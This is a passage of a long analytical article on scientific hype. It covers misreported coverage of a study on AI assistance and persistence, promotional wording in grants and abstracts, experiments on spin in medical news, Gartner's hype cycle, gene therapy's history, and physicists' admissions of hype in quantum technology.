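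| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved, AI group / control | Problems skipped, AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 16 in the first experiment, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant.

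There is good evidence that people did worse immediately after losing the AI assistant, and weaker evidence that they gave up more easily. The biologist Carl Bergstrom compared the design to having people dig holes, some with shovels and some with trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. People may do worse because they have lost a good tool, even if using it did them no harm. The control group had also solved about a dozen problems by themselves, and Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. Missing that practice is bad for a student, but it does not mean that AI eroded an ability the student already had.

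The Berkeley headline described a few fraction and reading problems as "hard things", and presented the results of a test taken straight afterwards as damage to an ability. Liu and colleagues state that they do not know whether the effect lasts even for hours. The headline would probably not have counted as exaggerated under Sumner and colleagues' coding scheme, because the experiments were randomised, which permits a causal claim, and the paper's title already makes the general claim that AI assistance "reduces persistence".

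Other headlines changed what the study had measured. In May, *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026), a story on Carnegie Mellon University's website, presented wrong answers as impaired brain performance. Days after the Berkeley release, *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, reported a loss of concentration, which the researchers had not measured either. The article also said the second experiment repeated the first result, without mentioning that the difference in skipping was not significant.

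Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, replied to Bergstrom that the press was misrepresenting the work and that the authors had never endorsed such language. Bergstrom answered that scientists can correct a university press release before it goes out and are responsible if they don't. Dubey works at UCLA, not Berkeley, and may not have seen that release. But in an earlier interview, quoted in Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, he had warned of a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of", a forecast that an experiment lasting about 15 minutes cannot support.

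## Does hype pay, and what does it cost?

Scientists have a reason to use stronger words if those words bring them grants, citations or news coverage. Critics worry that this harms everyone else through lost trust, wasted money and bad medical decisions. Both ideas are plausible, but showing that promotional language causes these effects is much harder than finding a correlation.

### Promotional words in grant applications

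Most studies of grant language cover only successful applications, because funders publish only those. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, compared successful and rejected applications. They had 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 that researchers at one American university had sent to the NIH or the National Science Foundation. Using the 139-word lexicon of Millar and colleagues, they found that about one word in every hundred was promotional.

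The Danish foundation funded 16.8% of its applications. The team adjusted for the applicants' age, gender, publications, citations and earlier grants, for the length and readability of the text, and for the amount requested, the year and the type of grant. After these adjustments, an application with one percentage point more promotional words (say 2% instead of 1%) had 46% higher odds of success. For a typical application, that means a chance of funding of about 20% instead of 15%.

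One percentage point is a large difference, equal to about 29 extra promotional words in a Danish application of average length. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, report a standard deviation of only 0.4 points in the share of promotional words in biomedical applications. A difference of that size would take the chance of success from about 15% to 17%. The raw averages are very close, with promotional words making up 1.02% of the text in funded Danish applications and 0.98% in rejected ones, a gap of roughly one word per application.

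Qiu, Peng and colleagues nevertheless write that promotional language "can increase the odds of being funded over 50%". That is a causal claim based on a correlation, though they also ask for studies that could test it. Their estimates closely match the earlier ones, but this is weak confirmation because largely the same team wrote both papers and studied applications to the same funders.

Peng and colleagues prefer a charitable explanation, in which innovative ideas attract warmer words and the words help busy reviewers recognise them. To estimate how innovative an application was, they looked at its reference list and gave it a high score if it combined journals that other researchers rarely cite together. Applications with 2% promotional words had an expected score of 12.3, compared with 11.0 for those with 1%. Among funded projects, the same difference in wording went with papers in more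 highly cited journals, whose average impact factor was 8.6 instead of 6.9. (The impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive. The team used it to predict citations and did not count how often anyone cited the papers themselves.)

However, innovativeness cannot explain why the promotional applications got more money, because the team found no link between an application's innovativeness score and its chance of funding. Other kinds of merit might. A scientist with excellent preliminary data may write more confidently, and the reviewers may be responding to the data. An applicant's publication record wouldn't fully capture the quality of that data.

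The team also ran an experiment without reviewers. A program replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, and a language model trained to recognise positive sentences scored the text before and after. When the program replaced every promotional word, about nine in ten of the American applications scored as less positive. This is unsurprising, because the program had removed the quality that the model measured. Some replacements also made the English worse, such as "a necessary need" for "an imperative need". The positivity score did not predict funding once the team accounted for the number of promotional words, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that those words work by making a text sound more positive.

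### Citations and public attention

The same uncertainty affects published papers. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) applied the lexicon to 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* published between 1991 and 2023. The analysis adjusted for journal, year, broad subject area, abstract length, number of authors and institutions, and how positive the abstract sounded overall. In an abstract of average length, raising the share of promotional words by one percentage point takes about two extra words.

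| Outcome | Increase per extra percentage point, unadjusted | Same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | 14% | 9% |
| Recent views on the Web of Science database | 37% | 16% |
| Mentions on Twitter/X | 12% | 4% |
| All online mentions | 11% | 5% |

The adjustments removed at least a third of every association, and better ones might remove more. The team didn't account for the authors' reputation, and it sorted all of science into three areas, so a fashionable topic within biology could raise both the praise and the citations. The ICLR study found a similar link between bold abstracts and citations, but the authors' fame might help explain that one too. Leading journals had already accepted every paper in Stavrova's sample, so the results cannot show whether promotional words help a paper get accepted.

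Stavrova and colleagues calculate that adding two promotional words to a typical abstract "amounts to an additional 33.6 citations" over 16 years. They used the unadjusted 14%, and the adjusted figure gives about 22 citations. Both estimates are correct only if the words cause the citations. They acknowledge that they cannot show this, and that papers with more promotional language may simply report better or more novel research.

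The link between promotional language and citations weakened over the three decades, while the links with online attention grew stronger. The team suspects that researchers have become more sceptical of such language and the public has not. Overuse may also have weakened the words, as Millar and colleagues suggested.

Any reward for promotional language may be smaller for women than for men. Papers with a female first author contained 6% less promotional language than those with a male one, and people often advise women to promote themselves more. But in 10 of the 24 analyses, promotional language was associated with a smaller gain for women than for men, and in none was it associated with a smaller gap between them.

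### What spin does to readers

To test whether wording changes people's minds, researchers have to give different readers different descriptions of the same results. Isabelle Boutron, who had earlier measured how common spin was in failed trials, did this with colleagues in the SPIIN trial (*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, 2014). They chose cancer trials with a non-significant primary outcome and spin in the abstract's conclusion, and rewrote each abstract without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original abstract or a rewritten one. The clinicians had experience publishing trials, running them or reviewing French grant applications.

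The main outcome was clinicians' rating, from 0 to 10, of whether the treatment would benefit patients. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without. The margin of error for the difference runs from almost zero to 1.35 points. Clinicians who read the abstracts with spin also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so they apparently noticed a problem but still thought better of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full article, which is some evidence that spin attracts attention even among experts.

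In a trial with Japanese primary care doctors, overstated conclusions made practically no difference to how beneficial the doctors thought a treatment was. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* that the researchers added the primary outcome to any abstract that did not properly report it, so that doctors could check the conclusion for themselves. This suggests that properly reporting the primary outcome in abstracts could be an easy remedy for spin, but only about a tenth of the invited doctors responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in research.

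Less experienced readers seem easier to sway. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, invented a trial of two drugs for back pain, "Naranex" and "Bulofil", and showed versions of its abstract to 297 people, four-fifths of them students. Naranex did better by 1.31 points in every version. When this difference was not statistically significant, the median agreement that Naranex was better was 1 out of 7 without spin and 6 with it. When the difference was significant, the median was 7, the top of the scale, with or without spin.

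That is an enormous effect, but the plain version stated that there was no significant difference, and the spun version left this out. Readers who know what a p-value of 0.06 means could have worked it out, but many of the students perhaps couldn't. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) found a moderate effect when working physiotherapists were given a real abstract with or without its spin.

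The best evidence on how spin affects the public comes from *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019). The trials recruited 900 people, nearly all of them patients, from an online health community, and each person read one news story about a drug. Readers of stories with spin rated the drug's likely benefit higher than readers of stories without it. The difference was 1.7 points out of 10 for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation, and 2.3 for randomised trials. These effects are two to three times as large as the effect among cancer clinicians.

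The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of spin, because the researchers also added warnings to the rewritten stories. One warning was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested in animals or cells are approved for patients. A story with no spin and no such warning would probably have scored in between. Still, the stories with spin had the same faults as the coverage of the 2016 stroke trial, and they gave many readers a considerably better impression of the treatment.

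### Do people lose trust?

Many critics fear that hype will eventually make people stop trusting science. In 2012, Making Science Public noted that nobody knew how strong this link was, and supported a call by research ethicists Zubin Master and David Resnik for studies to test it. Such studies have begun to appear, but most test whether people distrust a scientist when they encounter bold language, not whether they lose trust in science later, when the promise fails.

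*The hype effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten AI news videos about self-driving cars or finance. The videos differed in how much they exaggerated, whether they predicted good or bad outcomes, and who had supposedly made them. Neither the exaggeration nor the predicted outcome had much direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Viewers' opinions of the journalists and news sources depended more on their attitudes to AI, their emotions and who had supposedly made the video.

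People who felt more anxious after watching gave lower credibility ratings to scientists, journalists and sources. This could mean that alarmism reduces trust in a way that optimistic hype doesn't. But the researchers measured anxiety and did not control who became anxious, so people who already distrusted the news may have been the ones who became anxious. With ten videos and about 62 viewers for each, the experiment could also have missed modest effects. Most importantly, viewers saw only one video and never learned whether a forecast had come true, so the experiment did not test how years of disappointment would affect trust.

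Unrequested advice also seems to do little immediate damage. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, a randomised trial, compared a social media post about a study with the same post plus statements about what people should do. Average trust in scientists was 3.72 in both groups.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the effect of a broken promise. The study showed 328 British adults a government representative's announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. A randomly chosen half saw a version that sounded certain, and the rest saw one that acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then received information that conflicted with the announcement. People given the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further,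 by about a third of a standard deviation.

This experiment is good evidence that overconfidence can backfire once people see it contradicted. But it concerned a government in a pandemic, and participants saw the contradiction within the same short experiment. A patient who reads about a stroke treatment in 2016 may never hear that it failed in 2019, or may have forgotten the original promise by then.

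Surveys provide weaker evidence. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these people complained that the communication was incomprehensible, and 61% said it left out important information, such as harms and uncertainties. But people are not always good at explaining their own opinions, and the survey included only those who already had doubts.

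Trust in scientists has not collapsed. In a survey of 68 countries, people mostly trusted scientists (Cologna, 2025). *Trusting but forgetting impressive science* reports that an average of 40% of people in the United States have expressed a great deal of confidence in the scientific community since the 1970s. Promotional language in medical abstracts rose over roughly the same period. If hype quickly destroyed trust in science as a whole, trust should be lower than these surveys found. Hype may still have caused smaller losses or damaged particular fields, and trust might have risen without it.

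Caution has risks too. Stavrova and colleagues cite experiments in which expressing uncertainty made people trust a message and its source less. But *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025), which reports research with 2,034 people, found that people tended to consider scientists more trustworthy if they saw them as aware of their own limits. Perhaps people dislike a vague answer but respect someone who says clearly what is still unknown. A confident speaker may therefore gain some trust at first but lose more if the claim fails, and whether the speaker benefits overall depends on how likely anyone is to notice the failure.

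### Money and medical decisions

To show that hype misdirects research money, a study would have to show that a weaker project beat a stronger one because of its wording, for example by having new reviewers judge both without the praise. Neither of the two studies of grant applications did this. Finding more promotional words in funded applications is not enough.

If promotional words do help applicants win funding, applicants as a group still gain nothing from them. A foundation with money for 17 of every 100 applications will fund 17 whether everyone writes modestly or everyone calls their project groundbreaking. But each applicant has a reason to add more praise, because it could win them a grant that would otherwise go to someone else. Younger applicants may feel this pressure most. Qiu, Peng and colleagues found that promotional words made up about 1.2% of the text among the youngest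 group and 0.8% among the oldest, though this could also be a difference between generations.

Private investors certainly lose money on technologies that fail, as SanBio's did in 2019. But shares also fall after the failure of a trial that nobody oversold. To blame hype for the loss, one would have to know what investors would have paid if the company and the press had described the early results accurately. (Investment across whole fields raises further questions, which the research on hype cycles addresses.)

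There is better evidence of harm to patients. The promotion of hydroxychloroquine, a case of hype, and the 1995 scare about blood pressure drugs, a case of alarmism, both harmed patients. But these episodes were unusually prominent, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary exaggerated news story changes what a patient does.

Experiments on spin mostly measure opinions about a treatment, and people can change their opinion without changing their treatment. More than half of the patients in the 2019 trials by Boutron and colleagues said they relied on health news when making decisions about their health, so harm is likely, but the trials didn't measure it. Of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed in 2017, two examined how spin affected readers' interpretation, and only one of those involved real decisions. It compared published trials of antidepressants for anxiety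 with the US drug regulator's reviews, and found that the regulator had judged the trials with spin to be questionable or negative. That is reassuring about a regulator that examines the evidence itself, but a family doctor who has only the published abstract is much less able to judge the results.

### The case for enthusiasm

Some promotion is useful. A new field needs students, equipment and money before it has produced much, so somebody has to say why the work might be worth a career or a grant. If scientists waited until the benefits were certain, some good ideas would never be tested. Journalists have a similar problem. As Radford wrote in the article that Making Science Public quotes, nobody gets a headline by calling embryo stem-cell research "an expensive laboratory-based technology of unproven merit".

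Peng and colleagues add that reviewers have limited time and often judge ideas from outside their own speciality, so an applicant who explains why a method is new may help them notice it. They also think scientists can justifiably promote their work more in grant applications than in papers, because applications describe what scientists hope to do. This is reasonable, and Intemann takes a similar view.

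These arguments support enthusiasm about a question and forecasts that include their uncertainty. Master and Resnik place public statements about science on a scale that runs from established facts, through predictions with strong evidence, to exaggerations with no factual support. A field can recruit students with well-supported predictions, without calling a treatment effective before anyone has tested it properly. The argument from survival applies equally to fields that deserve money and fields that don't, so a funder can't use it to choose between them.

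Another defence is that experts discount the praise, though their discounting can be incomplete. The ICLR reviewers evidently discounted it, since they gave bold papers no better scores than modest ones, and the Japanese doctors did not rate treatments higher after reading an overstated conclusion. But in the SPIIN trial, even people who ran clinical trials themselves were somewhat more favourable to a treatment after reading spin.

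Discounting also hurts authors who didn't exaggerate. Tsujimoto and colleagues found that 67% of doctors who had led clinical research rated overstated conclusions as having low validity, compared with 49% of other doctors. But half of the doctors who had led research also gave sound conclusions a low rating, compared with 37% of the others.

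## Do new technologies go through a hype cycle?

SanBio could test its stroke treatment in one trial and announce that it had failed, but a whole field can't abandon a promise so easily, because thousands of people may have built careers and companies on it.

Harro van Lente, Arie Rip and other sociologists of expectations have studied how a promise turns into a commitment. Someone predicts, for example, that doctors will cure inherited diseases by replacing faulty genes. A funder finds this plausible and pays for a research programme. The programme needs a plan, so the general promise becomes a list of tasks, such as finding a virus that can carry a gene safely into liver cells. Laboratories hire people for these tasks, and other laboratories join for fear of falling behind. By then, many people would lose their grants or jobs if the field dropped the promise, so when results disappoint,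 they are more likely to change the timetable than the goal. In 1993 van Lente called this process a promise-requirement cycle.

Karami and Cramer see the European Union's Quantum Flagship, a large research programme, as an agenda that hype helped to create. *Assessing the journey of technology hype in the field of quantum technology* (2023) describes how the expectations that brought funding to quantum research also led people to ask about its ethics and whether it would produce the promised results.

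All of this can happen without anyone exaggerating. The commitment that keeps people working on a bad idea can also help them persist with a good one through years of failure.

### Gartner's curve

The best-known account of how such expectations change is the hype cycle, in which attention to a technology peaks, collapses and recovers to a steady level. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced it in 1995. In RexxInfo's *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, Howard Fosdick writes that Gartner had adopted his earlier "hype curve", often without crediting him. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the stages as follows.

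| Stage | Attention | Products and users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing to buy |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Media enthusiasm is at its highest, and start-ups crowd in | Expensive early products with almost no buyers |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail publicly, and the press loses interest | Some suppliers merge or fail, while others improve their products |
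| Slope of enlightenment | Interest recovers as companies learn where the technology is useful | Better products, with adoption rising from under 5% of the intended users |
| Plateau of productivity | People accept that the benefits are real | Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30% of the intended users |

It is less clear what the curve measures. In 2003 the vertical axis was "visibility" and the horizontal axis was "maturity". According to Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), the vertical axis now measures expectations, and the horizontal axis relates them to the technology's proven value over time. Visibility and expectations are different, since a fatal accident can make a technology more visible while lowering expectations of it.

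The curve also combines two others: a bell-shaped curve of early excitement and an S-curve of performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Linden and Fenn explain that analysts place a technology on the early part mainly by the amount of hype and on the later part mainly by its maturity, so the same height means different things on the two parts. Its meaning also varies between technologies, because each has its own scale. Mesh networks, a way of linking wireless devices, might get less attention at their peak than video on demand got at other stages.

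The time scale is equally imprecise. Linden and Fenn give two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for slow ones. Gartner's current description calls three to five years common, but its analyst Mark Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. A technology that has spent ten years in the trough could therefore still be following the cycle.

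Linden and Fenn wrote that the cycle sets up the expectation that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but they also listed many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, such as biometrics, went through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly. "Ghost" technologies worked but had too few customers, and other technologies became extinct when a competitor replaced them. These categories are sensible, but they cover nearly everything that can happen to a technology, so it is hard to say what would count against the model. They also don't predict very well, since video on demand was listed as a ghost and is now an ordinary way to watch television.

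### How many technologies follow it?

A fair test would pick technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, measure attention and adoption separately, and count how many followed the hype-cycle curve. Gartner's charts can't provide this evidence by themselves, because the analysts start with the curve and place every technology on it, so none can appear off it.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy and utilities sector from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas, they compared the charts with the number of news articles and internet searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and recommended that Gartner adopt an explicit mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*,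 also found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, but Steinert worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. The energy and utilities sector is also a difficult test of the model, because power stations take years to plan and build, and seven years of charts may be too few to show a full cycle.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts of emerging technologies. In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he notes that the first chart included object-oriented programming, which became standard, and "emergent computing", which people have forgotten. It also included speech recognition, which took decades longer to mature than people had expected. According to TechRecipe, Mullany counted more than 200 technologies across the charts, of which more than 50 appeared only once. Only a few, including cloud computing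 and 3D printing, had grown as predicted.

In 2024 *The Economist* extended Mullany's work with further data. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If both estimates apply to the same technologies, they imply the following for every 100:

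- 20 fall into the trough and recover.
- 30 fall into the trough and stay there.
- 50 never fall into it, and some of these become widely used without any drama.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites contrary evidence from Kaivo-Oja (2020), which examined 151 emerging technologies and found that most went through all five stages before becoming widely accepted. Such findings depend heavily on how a study determines which stage a technology has reached. A study that relies on Gartner's own placement of technologies on the curve will find the curve almost by definition, and one that starts from technologies that became widely accepted will leave out the failures.

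*The Economist*'s estimate is rough too, because Gartner's charts are a poor sample. Each chart shows only the technologies that analysts still consider worth watching, so those plotted past the trough are the survivors. Readers may therefore conclude that technologies normally recover from the trough. The charts also omit technologies that succeeded without the analysts noticing.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that some technologies go through a boom, a bust and a recovery, which is much weaker than Gartner's claim. It doesn't justify telling an investor that a technology will recover because it is in the trough. Gartner also advises companies not to buy a technology because it is fashionable, or ignore it because it has gone out of fashion. That advice holds up better, because it is sound whatever shape the curve has.

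### Three technologies and three histories

van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared phone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. (These superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that are still very cold, but much less so than earlier ones needed.) The team looked at statements about the future in the mass media and scientific journals. As Karami and Cramer explain, they separated general expectations about what a technology would be good for from expectations about particular projects.

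They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot", and that how these levels of expectation interact affects how well a field copes with disappointment. A field can survive a failed project if people still believe in the general promise and have another project to try. It copes less well if they thought the failed project was the only way to fulfil the promise.

The three technologies also had very different later histories. Internet calling had long been in the trough when Fenn (2002) reported, in *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, that it was recovering as companies started to use it. It is now routine. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986 led to talk of floating trains and power lines that waste no electricity. Engineers now use these materials in some magnets and cables, but ordinary metal still carries nearly all electric power.

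The peak of hype about gene therapy varied by country. Many people agree that scientists and the media oversold it in the early 1990s, but *Expectations and beliefs in science communication* reports that optimism differed considerably between British, Danish and German texts from that period.

In 1990 American doctors gave gene therapy to a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency, in the first approved trial for an inherited disease. She did well, but she was also taking a drug that supplied the enzyme she lacked, so nobody could tell how much the new genes had helped. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after a severe immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. Soon afterwards, French doctors restored the immune systems of most of the boys they treated for another immune deficiency. Several of them then developed leukaemia,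 because the inserted DNA had switched on a gene that can cause cancer.

Researchers kept working, partly on safer ways to deliver genes. The European Union approved a treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism in 2012, but its maker withdrew it five years later because there was almost no demand. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in 2017 and Zolgensma, for spinal muscular atrophy in young children, in 2019. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which edits a patient's own blood stem cells, for sickle cell disease. Doctors can also treat some people with haemophilia using gene therapy.

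A field can be oversold early and still succeed. These treatments don't justify the promises of the early 1990s, but it was also an overstatement to say in 2003 that the deaths and leukaemia cases showed the idea was hopeless. The success is also narrower than enthusiasts imagined. Most of the approved treatments are for rare diseases, and some cost more than $2 million per patient.

In hindsight, gene therapy's history looks somewhat like Gartner's curve, with a peak, a long trough and a recovery. But the field had more than one major setback. Some technologies never recover, and no one could have used the curve in 2003 to tell whether gene therapy would.

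### Counting papers, news and money

Researchers who study a whole field usually count its scientific papers, news stories or internet searches, add up the money invested, or collect forecasts. These measures can be useful, but growth in any one of them is not evidence of hype.

Karami and Cramer, citing Dedehayir and Steinert, treat a growing number of papers as one sign of hype around quantum technology. Their other signs are that expectations have spread to government and business and have shaped research programmes. All three signs would also appear in a field that was making rapid progress and describing it accurately.

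Investment is also a poor measure of hype, because it reflects what investors expect, and they may be right. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* notes that US venture capitalists invested more in 2018 than in 2000, at the height of the dotcom bubble. People often cite such figures to promote new technologies, but the article calls patents, papers, share prices and venture capital poor indicators of innovation, partly because they leave out how much money start-ups lose.

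A fall in attention is also hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 hospitals eventually buy a new kind of scanner, and local newspapers run a story each time a hospital gets its first one.

| Year | Hospitals with a scanner | News stories that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 500 | 300 |
| 4 | 800 | 300 |
| 5 | 950 | 150 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 50 |

News coverage rises sixfold and then collapses, although nobody is disappointed and more hospitals have the scanner every year. The total number of hospitals with the scanner follows an S-curve, so the number added each year rises and then falls. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) uses similar growth curves to reproduce the shape of the hype cycle in publications about OLEDs, a technology for making screens and lights. The match is only qualitative, but it shows that a curve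 can look like hype and disillusionment without any change in people's opinions.

Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study that looked at investment, use, media attention and public interest in generative AI, and found continued growth instead of a boom and bust. Together, these indicators are better evidence against a collapse than any one of them would be alone, but they can't show whether expectations of AI are too high or too low.

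Forecasts are the only one of these indicators that researchers can check directly against what happened. Researchers need to collect forecasts, including pessimistic ones, from records from the time, because people tend to remember the predictions that turned out spectacularly right or wrong.

### How analysts and companies use the charts

Companies use the curve to make decisions, whether or not it is accurate. In *Hype not noise*, Pollock and Williams ask whether hype has stopped being background noise and become part of how the technology business works. For their book *After Hype*, they interviewed Fenn and other analysts about how they make the charts.

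The analysts said that they use judgement to position a dot. They consider sales forecasts, briefings from suppliers, conversations with clients, media coverage and sometimes search data. A different analyst may be responsible for each dot, and one said that as many as 400 people could be involved in negotiating a single chart. Analysts have to defend their positions to colleagues, which gives some protection against enthusiasm. Less experienced analysts apparently like to move their dots forward every year, whether or not anything has changed.

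Gartner sorts its clients by how much risk they will accept. It may encourage an aggressive company to try a technology near the peak and advise a cautious one to wait until others have found the problems. One analyst knew of large American banks that had based their innovation budgets partly on the charts. Another recalled complaints from clients who had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to progress faster than it did.

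Suppliers also sometimes change their plans to fit the charts, so a chart may influence what it is supposed to measure. If enough companies postpone buying a technology because Gartner has placed it on the downward slope, sales will fall and the forecast will look correct. The interviews are good evidence that people react to the charts, but they can't show how often those reactions change what happens to a technology.

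Gartner also has to protect its reputation, since it sells subscriptions to its advice. One analyst said Gartner never moves a dot backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake. It sometimes does, though, as with two AI technologies in 2024. Gartner (2026) describes some technologies on its latest AI chart as "repositioned".

A technology can also disappear from a chart without having failed. One analyst described a three-year limit on entries, which makes room for newer ones. When Gartner dropped "big data", some people in the industry wondered whether the technology was in trouble.

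The analysts' most embarrassing mistake was underestimating the smartphone. One of them recalled that they had left it off the chart altogether, and they now use the mistake as a warning when they train new colleagues.

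## What does quantum technology show about hype?

In 2021 Gartner placed quantum computing at the "peak of inflated expectations" on its hype cycle, at least ten years from the plateau, according to *How media hype affects our physics teaching*. That position does not show which claims about quantum computing go too far, but some of the boldest claims were precise enough for other researchers to check.

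A quantum computer would be far faster than an ordinary, or classical, computer, but only at certain tasks. The best-established one is finding the prime factors of a large number, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can factor such numbers. Physicists also expect quantum computers to be good at simulating molecules, which themselves obey quantum mechanics. The case for using them on other tasks is weaker. All six university instructors interviewed for *How media hype affects our physics teaching* taught Shor's algorithm, which one called the "one good algorithm". He refused to teach quantum algorithms for machine learning because nobody had proved that they beat classical ones. Nobody knows how a quantum computer could efficiently solve NP-hard problems either, which include finding the shortest route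 through many cities. The article calls the claim that quantum computers could do this "scientifically absurd", which is a little strong because nobody has proved it impossible.

### What the most-cited papers promise

Karami and Cramer studied what scientists promise one another. They searched for papers on quantum technology and picked the ten most cited from each year between 2007 and 2023, which gave them 168 papers, half of them reviews. They then marked every passage that described a use case or made a projection about the future.

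Of the 152 passages with use cases, 86 were unspecific, 53 rather specific and only 13 specific. The most common use case was "faster computation in certain tasks", and authors often didn't name the tasks. Quantum chemistry counted as rather specific. One specific use case came from a review of drug discovery, in which quantum computing was expected to help predict how a drug behaves in the body and so reduce the number of false leads.

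Vague statements are not necessarily exaggerated. "Faster computation in certain tasks" is quite a cautious description of what a quantum computer should do. Karami and Cramer counted expectations without checking them against the evidence, so their figures mainly show how rarely these papers make claims that could turn out wrong. One review did include a dated forecast, reporting that a grid of 49 superconducting qubits might outperform a conventional computer "perhaps as early as 2017". Google announced such a result in 2019, with 53 qubits, so the forecast was a bit early but otherwise good.

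Expectations about quantum computing also spread to fields further from quantum physics, where writers seem to have stated them less cautiously. In 2008 a review by quantum physicists described the "promise" of solving "certain computational tasks" more efficiently. In 2023 an article on healthcare in an engineering journal stated that quantum computing "helps in making critical decisions significantly quicker than classical computing". Chemists, whose field is closer to quantum physics, also discussed how to combine quantum methods with their existing ones. Quantum sensors, which use quantum effects to make precise measurements, are nearer to practical use than quantum computers, but they appeared in 29 passages, compared with 164 for quantum computing. Karami and Cramer think that a more mature technology leaves less room for speculation.

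The study is small for drawing conclusions about whole fields. Karami and Cramer infer that expectations about quantum computing became more frequent in the later years, but ten papers a year is limited evidence for this. They don't claim that scientists now express expectations more often in general. They judged how far authors were from quantum physics by the name of the journal. Their search also required words such as "application" or "use" in addition to the quantum terms, which favours papers that discuss use cases. A second coder checked a tenth of the passages and, after two rounds of revising the scheme, agreed with the first on 75%, so the line between "rather specific" and "specific" is uncertain.

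### What physicists say among themselves

Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues asked 24 quantum physicists about hype in five online focus groups in late 2022. Most admitted to hyping their own work, especially in the abstracts and introductions of their papers, and most gave funding as the main reason. One said that a professor who wants a grant "has to jump on the hype train". The physicists blamed scientists at least as much as companies and marketing departments, and they blamed journalists less.

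Some of this hype was deliberate. One physicist said that he and his colleagues were "much more pessimistic" among themselves than with outsiders, and that in private they might expect something in 20 years, not five. Another described believing that a result was ten years away, promising it for next year, and then asking for one more year. Such a forecast is an overstatement even if the technology eventually works, because the speaker does not believe the date. These examples are hard to explain as enthusiasm, though Caulfield may well be right that most hype involves little lying.

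Other participants had tried to resist hype. One gave up arguing with an aggressive press office and only checked its wording, so its articles contained "not a single false sentence" but were still hyped. Another refused to let the marketing team exaggerate his group's breakthrough, and the team never published the press release. Several participants feared that funders would leave if the field failed to deliver. They also worried that a few fashionable topics would get the money while other good work went unfunded.

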